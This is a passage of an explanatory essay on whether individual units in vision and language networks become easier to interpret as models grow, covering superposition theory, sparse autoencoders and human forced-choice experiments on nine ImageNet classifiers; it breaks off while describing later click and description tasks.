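# Neuron interpretability and model scale in vision and language networks

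## What a unit is, what scale is, and why one might affect the other

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose settings, called parameters, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Training can produce a network that names the object in a photograph or continues a text, but it does not explain how the network does so. Interpretability researchers try to explain this, often by studying what individual neurons, the smallest working parts of a network, respond to. In image classifiers, they have found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to the heads of dogs, but the responses of many neurons have no such clear description.

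Networks have grown by several orders of magnitude since researchers began studying neurons this way, but the results so far suggest that growth has not made neurons easier to interpret. In a study of nine vision models, participants found the neurons of larger and newer networks no easier to predict than those of an old, small one. In language models, automatically written explanations matched the neurons less well as the models grew. It is harder to tell whether size itself is the cause, because "size" covers several quantities and a single neuron may be the wrong thing to study.

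### Units and how researchers inspect them

Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. In a fully connected layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, the same small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid with one number per position. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, follow the common practice of interpreting that grid, called a channel, as a single thing. The word *unit* covers both a neuron in a fully connected layer and a channel in a convolutional one. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for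 a given input.

Only some of the numbers inside a network make sensible units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that if a layer doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of its numbers separately, an engineer could rotate the whole list, like the axes of a graph, and undo the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing the network's behavior. The individual entries then have no special status. A function such as the ReLU, which acts on each entry separately, breaks this symmetry and makes training more likely to align concepts with entries. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for entries in layers of this sort, and they add that concepts often fail to align with entries even there.

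To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher usually runs a large collection of inputs through the network and looks at the ones that activate the unit most. If the top dozen images all contain a dog's snout, the researcher would guess that the unit responds to dog snouts. With a language model, the researcher reads the passages on which the neuron is most active. Image networks allow a second method, *feature visualization*, in which the researcher starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the unit's activation until the unit responds strongly.

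Both methods show only the extreme end of a unit's behavior, which can make the unit look more selective than it is. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, many neurons had a large weight for one concept and small weights for a few others. The strongest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main concept, while the weaker ones come from a mixture. Earlier work had found neurons of this kind in language models. "Interpretability" therefore means little without a specified test. A unit's interpretability is how well a person, or a machine standing in for one, can say or predict what the unit responds to in a stated task, and the same unit may do well in one task and badly in another.

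### What grows when a network grows

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the width of the layers (how many units each one has), the depth (how many layers there are), the amount of training data, or the compute (the total arithmetic used in training). These often increase together, but they don't have to. Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine networks ranging from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some pairs differ mainly in one respect. For example, the nine include the standard network ResNet-50, a wider version of it, and a version trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

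A more accurate network is not always a larger one. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 60 million parameters. GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, clearly outperformed it two years later with about a ninth as many. If more accurate networks are found to have more readable units, the cause could therefore be their design or training rather than their size.

Width is the kind of scale most directly relevant to the theory below because it sets how many units the network has at a given point. Adding layers also adds units, but at other stages of the processing. Adding data gives the network more to learn with the same number of units.

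### Polysemanticity and superposition

A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the discovery of polysemantic neurons to a paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who found some neurons with one coherent meaning and others that represented "strange mixtures of ideas". They concluded that neurons might not be the right pieces for understanding a network. The online essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives neurons that fire for both "poetry" and "dice" as a typical example from vision models.

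Elhage and colleagues offer an explanation for why training would produce such a thing. They assume that a network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the neurons of a layer. The more strongly the concept is present, the more strongly the network adds in its pattern. A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, so if it has to carry a third concept, some of the directions must overlap. *Superposition* means that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction spread over several neurons.

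The smallest interesting case has two neurons, A and B, and three concepts, say dog, car and piano. When the concepts are equally important and equally rare, Elhage and colleagues find that the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three directions of length one spaced 120 degrees apart. Suppose the dog direction is midway between the axes of the two neurons. A dog then adds 0.71 to both neurons, a car adds −0.97 to A and 0.26 to B, and a piano adds 0.26 to A and −0.97 to B. To read a concept back, the next step of the network measures how far the two activations point along that concept's direction, by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and then applies a ReLU to the sum.

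Any two of the three directions have an overlap of −½. With only a dog present, the three measurements are therefore 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the readout is exactly right. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the readout stays exact at any strength of the single concept.

| Present in the input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readout: dog | Readout: car | Readout: piano |
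|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| piano | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dog and car | −0.26 | 0.97 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two concepts are present at once, each lowers the other's readout by half a point. If the car is only half as strong as the dog, its readout falls to zero. When all three concepts are equally strong, their directions cancel and both neurons output zero. Shi and colleagues note that no readout of any kind could distinguish this from an input that contains none of the three.

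Neuron A's activation rises for dogs, rises a little for pianos and falls for cars, so the neuron is polysemantic. Rotating the triangle does not help, because at most one of the three directions can leave a neuron's activation unchanged, so the neuron responds to at least two concepts at any rotation. When an input contains only one concept, the two neurons together show which concept it is and how strongly it is present, but a researcher who examines them one at a time will still find that both are polysemantic.

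How well this arrangement works depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each of the three appears independently in 1 per cent of inputs, about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one. If each appears in 30 per cent, the figure is about one in three. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by training small networks to compress a list of artificial concepts into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. With five concepts of unequal importance and a middle layer of two entries, the network kept only the two most important concepts when all five were present in every input. When each concept was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four, in pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

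The middle layer in that experiment had no ReLU, so its entries were not neurons in the strict sense. A further experiment fixed this by using 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 concepts. Every neuron was monosemantic when the concepts were common (each present in 30 per cent of inputs or more), and highly polysemantic when each concept was present in only one input in a thousand. At intermediate frequencies, the same layer contained both kinds, and the neurons that carried the most important concepts tended to be monosemantic. Real networks show the same mixture, which is some reason to take the toy model seriously, though Elhage and colleagues are much less confident that its neat geometry carries over.

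A polysemantic neuron is still only weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two neurons store two concepts in directions at right angles to each other, but 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the concepts don't overlap, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as concepts. In these networks, random starting weights can put several concepts on the same neuron, and common training pressures can keep them there. Making a network larger therefore may not eliminate polysemantic neurons.

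If concepts are directions and neurons are only the axes, a researcher can try to find the directions. The most widely used tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary at the same time, and the dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Each direction is an *SAE feature* with its own activation for every input, so a researcher can inspect it, like a neuron, through the inputs that activate it most strongly. On the triangle, an ideal SAE would learn three features, one for each concept, and only one would activate when a dog appears. In real networks, nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare with. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE may split one concept into several features. They also cite a result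 that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score does not show that an SAE has found the network's own concepts.

### Why size might help, and why it might not

One optimistic prediction, from Zimmermann and colleagues, is that a larger model needs less superposition because it can dedicate more units to its concepts. Elhage and colleagues build the same hope into their preferred working definition of a "feature", their word for a concept. They define it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, and they call this definition slightly circular. It may work well enough elsewhere, but on the question of scale it assumes what an experiment would have to show.

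Scale might also make units easier to interpret by improving the concepts a network learns. Zimmermann and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like those of people. Perhaps these models have learned the properties that people use, in which case a unit that tracks such a property should be easier for a person to name. This last step is weak, because a network could make humanlike decisions using directions spread over hundreds of neurons, and its single neurons would be no more readable.

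Larger networks also learn more, which counts against both arguments. Crowding depends on the ratio of concepts to neurons. Suppose a layer grows from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 while the number of concepts it represents grows from 3,000 to 9,000. Concepts per neuron rise from 3 to 4.5, so the neurons are more crowded even though there are twice as many. If the number of concepts had grown only to 5,000, the ratio would have fallen to 2.5. These numbers are invented, since nobody has counted the concepts in a real network, but they illustrate that adding neurons reduces crowding only if the number of concepts grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

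Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition disappears with enough scale, stays a constant share of what a network represents, or grows. Their results from toy networks suggest that the share stays constant, at least in the simplest case. With 400 equally important and equally rare concepts and 30 dimensions, they report that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of concepts learned, so the ratio of concepts to dimensions stays the same.

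That result holds as long as there are far more concepts than the layer can represent. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines the same toy model as the layer gets wider. It finds a critical width that grows roughly in proportion to the number of concepts active at once. Below this width, the network represents only some of the concepts. Above it, the network represents all of them, so widening the layer adds no more concepts, and the error falls in inverse proportion to the width. If this picture is right, the argument from room applies only once a network is wide enough for its data. Nobody knows how wide that is for photographs or text.

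Language models are probably far short of it. Elhage and colleagues observe that these models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, whose names must appear less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Text has a very long tail of such items. Rare concepts are also the easiest to pack together, because they seldom occur at the same time, and a larger model presumably represents more of them. A similar pattern appears within a single vision network, InceptionV1, where the share of polysemantic neurons rises from the early layers to the late ones. A natural explanation is that late layers represent more specific concepts, which are rarer (a floppy ear appears less often than an edge).

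If this account is right, widening a layer while the data stay fixed should reduce superposition, at least eventually, whereas adding data at a fixed width should increase it. Mixture-of-experts networks activate only a small part of their neurons for each input, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in them for that reason. A study in which width, data and design all vary together cannot separate these effects.

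### Olah's curve and Nanda's objection

The idea that better models have better concepts is older than the toy models. In about 2017, Chris Olah, a leading researcher on single neurons and a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, drew a well-known curve for a talk, plotting how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, later published it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). The curve starts high, with models as simple as linear regression, whose coefficients anyone can read. It then drops into what people came to call the valley of confused abstractions, where a model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs and uses muddled substitutes. As models get stronger, their concepts become crisper and the curve climbs, up to about human level. Past that point it falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become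 alien. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Olah described these as abstractions that would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but would take more and more effort to understand.

The main evidence Hubinger reports for the climb is that Olah found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet. InceptionV1 is the stronger model but has far fewer parameters. Taken at face value, the comparison supports linking interpretability to strength but not to size. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed Hubinger's post, doubted even the link to strength. Filan granted that stronger image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but did not think anyone could reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the network builds them. Filan also argued more generally that a concept may be easy to understand but hard to recover from the parts one can inspect. People easily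 understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists still struggle to identify them from the brain's wiring.

Olah later asked readers, in a comment on the online post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, not to take the curve too seriously and said it had only ever been a vague intuition. Olah still defended a rough empirical pattern. For recognizing handwritten digits, a model with no hidden layer is easy to understand and one with a single hidden layer is very hard. Large convolutional networks trained on digits or on small colour photographs are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah calls these observations qualitative and unsystematic. They also cover only networks with up to a few tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

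In the same comment, Olah considers several possible explanations for the pattern. The original one was that weak models have confused concepts. Another is overfitting, in which a network memorizes peculiarities of its training examples. The later models in the series learned from harder datasets, which may have given them less opportunity to overfit. A third is that the later models had less superposition. Overfitting and superposition could also work together, since memorized peculiarities are very rare and therefore well suited to being stored in superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision models, or only to the ones Olah studied. Olah suspects a mixture of several of these, but thinks superposition is the main cause in language models, because their concepts seem to be much rarer than those of vision models. If so, a trend found in image networks is a poor guide to language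 networks, even when both get "bigger" in the same sense.

Neel Nanda, who works on the interpretability of language models, had already argued that the curve fails there. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda observes that transformers (the standard design for language models) with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones. With images the reverse was true, and tiny models were very hard to interpret. The post's author replies that both facts could fit the curve if one-layer transformers are on its left-hand slope and the large models of the day were still in the valley. That is possible, but unless someone can say beforehand where on the axis a given model belongs, almost any result will fit some part of the curve. A comment in the same discussion offers a more specific reason for the difference between the two fields. It suggests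 that words arrive as discrete items, which may lend themselves to logical procedures, while an image network has to use much of its capacity to turn raw pixels into anything meaningful.

Nanda's observation is about whole networks, and a small network can be easy to understand as a whole even if its individual neurons are hard to interpret. One early demonstration of sparse autoencoders on a language model decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer because the neurons were poor units of analysis. Another commenter suggests that the curve might still hold if the vertical axis measured the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain. A tiny transformer would then score low because it does so little, even if people understood nearly all of it. A larger model could score higher even if its average neuron were harder to interpret.

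## Tests with people on nine vision models

Olah's impression that InceptionV1 is easier to understand than AlexNet came from inspecting units, without measuring how often people's guesses about a unit were right. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) provided a way to measure this, the *forced-choice task*, and tried it on InceptionV1. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the task to compare InceptionV1 with eight other networks. All nine have between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

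### The forced-choice task

A participant sees two sets of nine photographs, the *reference images*, on a screen. The set on the right activates a certain unit very strongly, and the set on the left activates it least. Two more photographs, the *query images*, are stacked between the sets, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant has to pick the query image that belongs with the set on the right.

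Suppose the nine images on the right show dogs in different settings, such as snow, grass and sofas, while those on the left show plates of food. If one query image is a terrier and the other a bowl of soup, the choice is easy. Often it is harder, because the images on the right share only a texture or a small round shape, or seem to have nothing in common. The participant clicks 1, 2 or 3 next to the chosen image to indicate confidence, and the screen then shows whether the choice was correct. Participants don't need to know what a unit is; Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the images on the right were the "favorite images" of a computer program. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

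The query images are always photographs, but the reference images can be natural (photographs from a large collection) or synthetic (feature visualizations). Borowski and colleagues included natural references as a simple baseline and found that they worked better than synthetic ones. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison online with 130 people for each kind of reference image and got the same result. There had been good reason to expect the opposite. A unit that responds to feathers will have birds among its top photographs, and a viewer cannot tell whether the feathers, the beaks or the sky behind them matter, whereas a feature visualization should contain only what drives the unit.

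| Test on InceptionV1 | Reference images per trial | Correct with natural images | Correct with feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 10 people | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 92% | 82% |
| Laboratory, 23 other people | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 91% | 72% |
| Laboratory, the same 23 people | 1 strongest | 73% | 64% |
| Online, 260 people | 9 strongest, 9 weakest | 84% | 65% |

Without any reference images, the ten people in the first experiment performed close to chance, so both kinds of reference are informative. When they answered correctly, they were almost four seconds faster with photographs than with the other kind. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Units that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable were at most slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

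The query images were photographs, which may have given reference photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues consider this the right test because people want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. Another likely reason for the result is that feature visualizations push a unit far outside its normal range. They activated units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When the researchers stopped the synthesis early, at the activation level that photographs reach, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

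The absolute scores in the table also vary a good deal for the same network and task. With feature visualizations and a full set of references, accuracy was 82 per cent in one experiment, 72 in another and 65 in a third. The experiments differed in their participants and their sample of units. Scores from separate studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing networks, which need to be tested with the same procedure and pool of participants.

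Borowski and colleagues also took the query images from opposite extremes to get the best performance people could reach. Some participants answered correctly by elimination, spotting the image that belonged on the left. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that this strategy inflated scores by different amounts in different networks.

### Nine networks and 767 units

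The nine networks in the 2023 study all classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) is the oldest and smallest. The study also includes ResNet-50, a wider version called Wide ResNet-50, and DenseNet-201, which has many more layers. The largest networks are ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional design, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, which applies the standard design of language models to patches of an image. A second ResNet-50 had adversarial training, which makes a network robust to tiny pixel changes designed to fool it. CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B learned from a larger dataset of 400 million images with captions instead of category labels.

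Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network. They picked a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the late layers, which tend to have the most units, would not dominate the sample. For each unit they prepared ten different trials and collected three answers to each, so about 30 people judged every unit. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant completed at least five practice trials, 40 real ones and five with an obvious answer, and never saw the same unit twice. For every combination of network and kind of reference image, the researchers recruited until 63 people had passed the quality checks. These checks excluded people who missed more than one of the obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same position on the screen more than 90 per cent of the time.

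More than 1,900 people gave 133,310 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 passed. The other 43 per cent were rejected, which is a large share, though about 10,600 of these failed only because the person had taken part before. Keeping only attentive participants probably raises the scores somewhat, but it should not favor one network over another, because the same rules applied to all nine.

The researchers published the responses, including the rejected ones, as a dataset called *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It records the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each response, and includes the images that participants saw. Its main purpose is to help others build automatic measures of interpretability, because tests with people are expensive. The study cost about $12,000 and covered only a small sample of units. Testing all the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet alone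 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### No network beat GoogLeNet

With natural reference images, all the networks scored about 80 per cent, and most of the differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The most recent designs, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, did worse, but the gaps are small. Colin and colleagues quote scores from the study of 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the vision transformer.

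Better classifiers did not have more readable units either. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, and their scores with natural images did not vary with it. Zimmermann and colleagues also ranked the networks by how closely their decisions resemble people's, which was one reason they had expected scale to help. People did not find the units of networks with more humanlike decisions easier to predict.

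Feature visualizations gave lower scores than photographs in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. They did not test feature visualizations in the two vision transformers because the usual procedure produced incoherent images there, and they considered an existing fix, which added large amounts of noise, hard to justify. Participants' confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones in almost all the networks when they saw photographs, but in at most two networks when they saw feature visualizations.

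The clearest difference between networks involved the adversarially robust ResNet-50. With synthetic references, it did significantly better than the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than every other network except GoogLeNet. The two versions have the same architecture and size, so the gain comes from training. Changing pixels to raise a unit's activation often produces patterns that look like noise to people, for the same reason that tiny changes can fool an ordinary network. A robust network is less sensitive to such patterns, so its feature visualizations should look cleaner. Even for the robust version, photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic references.

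With synthetic images, scores fell as classification accuracy rose, but this could reflect a visualization method that works less well on newer networks rather than units that are harder to read. Researchers had developed feature visualization mostly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that its settings did not carry over to other networks. They therefore wrote a procedure that adjusts two important settings, the number of steps and the pressure toward varied images, separately for each unit. They left the method's other choices unchanged, and these may still favor GoogLeNet. Scores with natural images, which need no such method, did not fall as accuracy rose.

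### Differences between units and layers

Units within one network varied considerably, even though the networks' averages were close. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a unit is easier to interpret if it responds to one spot in the image instead of a wide area, or if it responds to only a few images. Neither property predicted the scores. For the first, the rank correlations were between −0.24 and 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

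A layer's position mattered only in the two CLIP networks. The table gives the rank correlation between a layer's depth and the average score of its units with natural images. It also shows how far the units that are easy with one kind of reference image are also easy with the other.

| Network | Score and depth of layer | Scores with natural and synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.37* |
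| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.27* |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39* | 0.11 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | −0.16 | 0.46* |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64* | not tested |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.31* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.*

In the CLIP networks, later layers had more readable units. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that training on very large datasets might make late layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones. That is possible, but the CLIP networks also have a different training objective. They learn to match images with captions, while the ordinary versions learn to predict category labels. Captions name the things that people notice in a picture, so they might push the late layers toward concepts that people have words for, regardless of the number of images. Training the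 same network on caption datasets of different sizes, or on 400 million images with category labels, would separate the two explanations.

The correlations in the second column of figures suggest that a unit's readability depends partly on whether people see photographs or feature visualizations. In ResNet-50, the units that people could predict from photographs were mostly not the ones they could predict from feature visualizations. Even the highest correlation, 0.46 in Wide ResNet-50, is moderate. Part of the disagreement is noise, because each score is based on only 30 answers.

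### Beyond a unit's strongest responses

The choice of query images explains much of the 80 per cent score, which seems high for randomly chosen units in networks that nobody designed to be readable. In the standard version of the task, the 180 or so images that activate a unit most become references and the next 20 become queries, out of some 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set. Participants therefore see one query image from the top 0.02 per cent and a similarly extreme one from the bottom.

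Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same reference images but less extreme query images, taken from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations and from the matching low percentiles. Accuracy with natural references fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With feature visualizations, which the researchers tested only on ResNet-50, accuracy dropped close to chance.

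The researchers describe the first step as a slight increase in difficulty, but it is large when measured by how many training images activate the unit more strongly than the query image does. That number is roughly 12,800 at the 99th percentile and about 190,000 at the 85th. Even the hardest version compares an image from the upper part of the range with one from the lower part. The researchers did not test whether people can predict how a unit responds to the 70 per cent of images that lie between the two.

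Units that were easy in the standard task did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones, and the size of the drop was only weakly related to the original score. The standard score is therefore a weak guide to whether a person understands a unit's ordinary behavior. Because of a mistake, only 63 of the 80 units were shared across all versions of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues saw the same rapid decline when they compared only those 63.

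In the toy network with directions for dogs, cars and pianos, a participant can do well on the standard task while missing part of what a unit does. Neuron A's activation rises for dogs, rises a little for pianos and falls for cars. If all the concepts appear at equal strength, the images that activate it most are dogs and those that activate it least are cars. A participant choosing between another dog and another car will always be right, without learning that the neuron also responds to pianos. When the query images are less extreme, pianos start to appear, and the reference images don't help the participant place them.

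Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection, that their harder task might be unfair. If a unit behaved one way at the very top of its range and another way below, references from the top would not help people judge queries from further down. They plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single peak with smoothly thinning tails and no separate bump at the top. They take this as a sign that the harder queries involve the same kind of behavior as the references. The check is weaker than they suggest, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet while the harder task used the two ResNets, and because a mixture of several concepts can also produce a smooth distribution. Even if a unit does behave differently lower down, the low scores still indicate that people who have seen only its top images have misunderstood it.

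People might still be able to learn a unit's ordinary behavior from better examples. Participants in this experiment saw no reference images from the middle of the range, so the results show a limit of the usual way of explaining units and leave open whether the units themselves can be explained.

The 2021 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar limit at the top of the range. They took photographs that strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a square, in two different places. Participants had to say which of the two covered versions activated the unit more. To answer, a person who knows that a unit responds to pictures of dogs must also know whether it responds to the eyes or to the whole face. Across 18 units, people were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images and about 67 per cent of the time with either feature visualizations or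 photographs. Always choosing the version in which the main object was less covered gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time. Reference images that let people score over 80 per cent in the forced-choice task thus help very little when people have to work out which part of the picture matters.

### How much the comparison shows about scale

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the nine networks show no practically relevant differences, a threshold they defined in advance. In a pilot with members of their laboratory, GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 differed by 10 percentage points, and they decided that a gap of this size would matter in practice. They calculated that detecting it reliably would require about 86 units per network, and chose 84 because that number divided evenly among participants.

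Their experiment was much better for comparing networks than for judging single units. If people answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, 30 independent answers give a standard error of about 7 points, so a unit with a true score of 80 could easily come out at 70 or 90. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since the 30 answers cover only ten sets of images. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an image-similarity model. They estimate that, because of this noise, even a perfect predictor of readability would have a correlation of no more than about 0.82 with the measured scores.

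Averaging over units removes much of the noise. In the pilot, single-unit scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per network, a network's average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two networks has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A gap of 10 points would therefore stand out, but a gap of 3 points, such as the one between ResNet-50 and the vision transformer, is well within the noise.

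The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale within the range it covers, but it cannot rule out a gradual one. The largest network has thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest, which is fewer than four doublings. If each doubling added one point, the largest network would score less than four points above the smallest, and a comparison of two networks could easily miss that difference. However, the results show no sign of such a gain, since the largest networks scored below GoogLeNet.

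Zimmermann and colleagues write in the paper's summary that the newest networks appear even less interpretable than older ones, and they mention a possible regression. On their project page, they go further and say that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models. A small decline is compatible with "no practically relevant" differences, because real differences can be smaller than 10 points. But most of the differences with natural images are not significant, so the evidence that newer networks are less interpretable is much weaker than the evidence that they are no more interpretable.

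GoogLeNet's lead may also be due to how the researchers sampled units. Following earlier work, they drew GoogLeNet's units only from the last layers of each of its main blocks. In the other convolutional networks they also included layers from inside the blocks, and in the vision transformers they used only the feedforward layers. If the ends of blocks have more readable units, this sampling would favor GoogLeNet. In ConvNeXt-B, some of the sampled units are block outputs to which the network applies no ReLU or similar function directly. There is less reason to expect concepts to line up with such units, given Elhage and colleagues' argument about when single entries have a special status.

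The ranking by size does not isolate the effect of size either, since ConvNeXt-B also differs from GoogLeNet in design and training procedure. The cleanest comparison is between ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50, which have the same depth and similar training. Widening the layers did not bring the improvement that less crowding should produce. This is a mild test, however, because the standard Wide ResNet-50 doubles the width of each block's inner layers but not its output. If the wider network also learned more concepts, its units could be as crowded as those of ResNet-50.

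Zimmermann and colleagues could not test the largest vision models because their weights were not public. One of these had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, the largest model they tested. They consider it unlikely that testing more models would change their findings much. Interpretability showed no sign of increasing with scale across their nine networks, but this provides little evidence about models that are so much larger.

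They also defend their task. No accepted standard exists for measuring interpretability, and the task closely resembles what researchers do when they look at a unit's top images and guess what it responds to. It used the two most common methods of explanation, which they also regard as the best available. The networks might already be interpretable by some method that nobody has found yet, but they could detect no benefit from scale with existing methods. This is a fair defence of the task as a test of current practice. However, the task tests for less than researchers usually want, since a participant only has to recognize a match, not say what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when people chose correctly, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

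Studying single units assumes that the network assigns its concepts to individual units. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this approach cannot be entirely misguided because people do much better than chance, though they grant that this does not rule out concepts spread over many units. Their result is weak evidence for the assumption, because people would also do much better than chance on neuron A in the toy network, where all three concepts are spread over two neurons.

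## Later tests with people, with a corrected task and different units

A person who understands nothing about a unit should score 50 per cent on the forced-choice task, and in 2026 Colin and colleagues tested this. They repeated the task on two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's range (around rank 25,000 out of 50,000). These images show almost nothing about what activates the unit. Participants still saw the weakly activating images and the two query images.

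They scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9), both significantly above 50 per cent. People could reach these scores by elimination. In one trial, for example, the weakly activating images clearly show that the unit is not a corn detector, so the query image that resembles them cannot be the answer.

### Which of the two networks comes out ahead

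The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, about twice the gap between the networks' original scores. Although ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, ViT-B/32 is further above its own baseline, so Colin and colleagues argue that the ranking reverses.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over that baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
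| Gain divided by the room above the baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 |

The reversal depends on subtracting the baseline, which favors the network with the lower baseline. If people had answered every question correctly for both networks, ResNet-50 would have gained 40 points and ViT-B/32 46.4. The last row of the table corrects for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, a standard correction for guessing. Colin and colleagues do not make this calculation, which is done here from their figures and gives a tie. The result can be read as the share of trials that people understood, if they did as well as the control group on all the others. That assumption may be wrong too, but the control experiment gives no firm reason to rank either network above the other.

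It also weakens the comparison of all nine networks, because nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven. Two networks with the same raw score of 80 per cent would have corrected scores of 0.6 and 0.5 if their baselines were 50 and 60 per cent. Similar raw scores could therefore hide moderate differences in either direction between larger and smaller networks. In the one pair with known baselines, the larger network had the lower baseline, but correcting for this only brought it level with the smaller one.

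### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They also tested SAE features from the last layer of each model instead of neurons. In both tasks, a participant sees a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where the feature is active in each photograph. In the first task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the feature should appear. In the second, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

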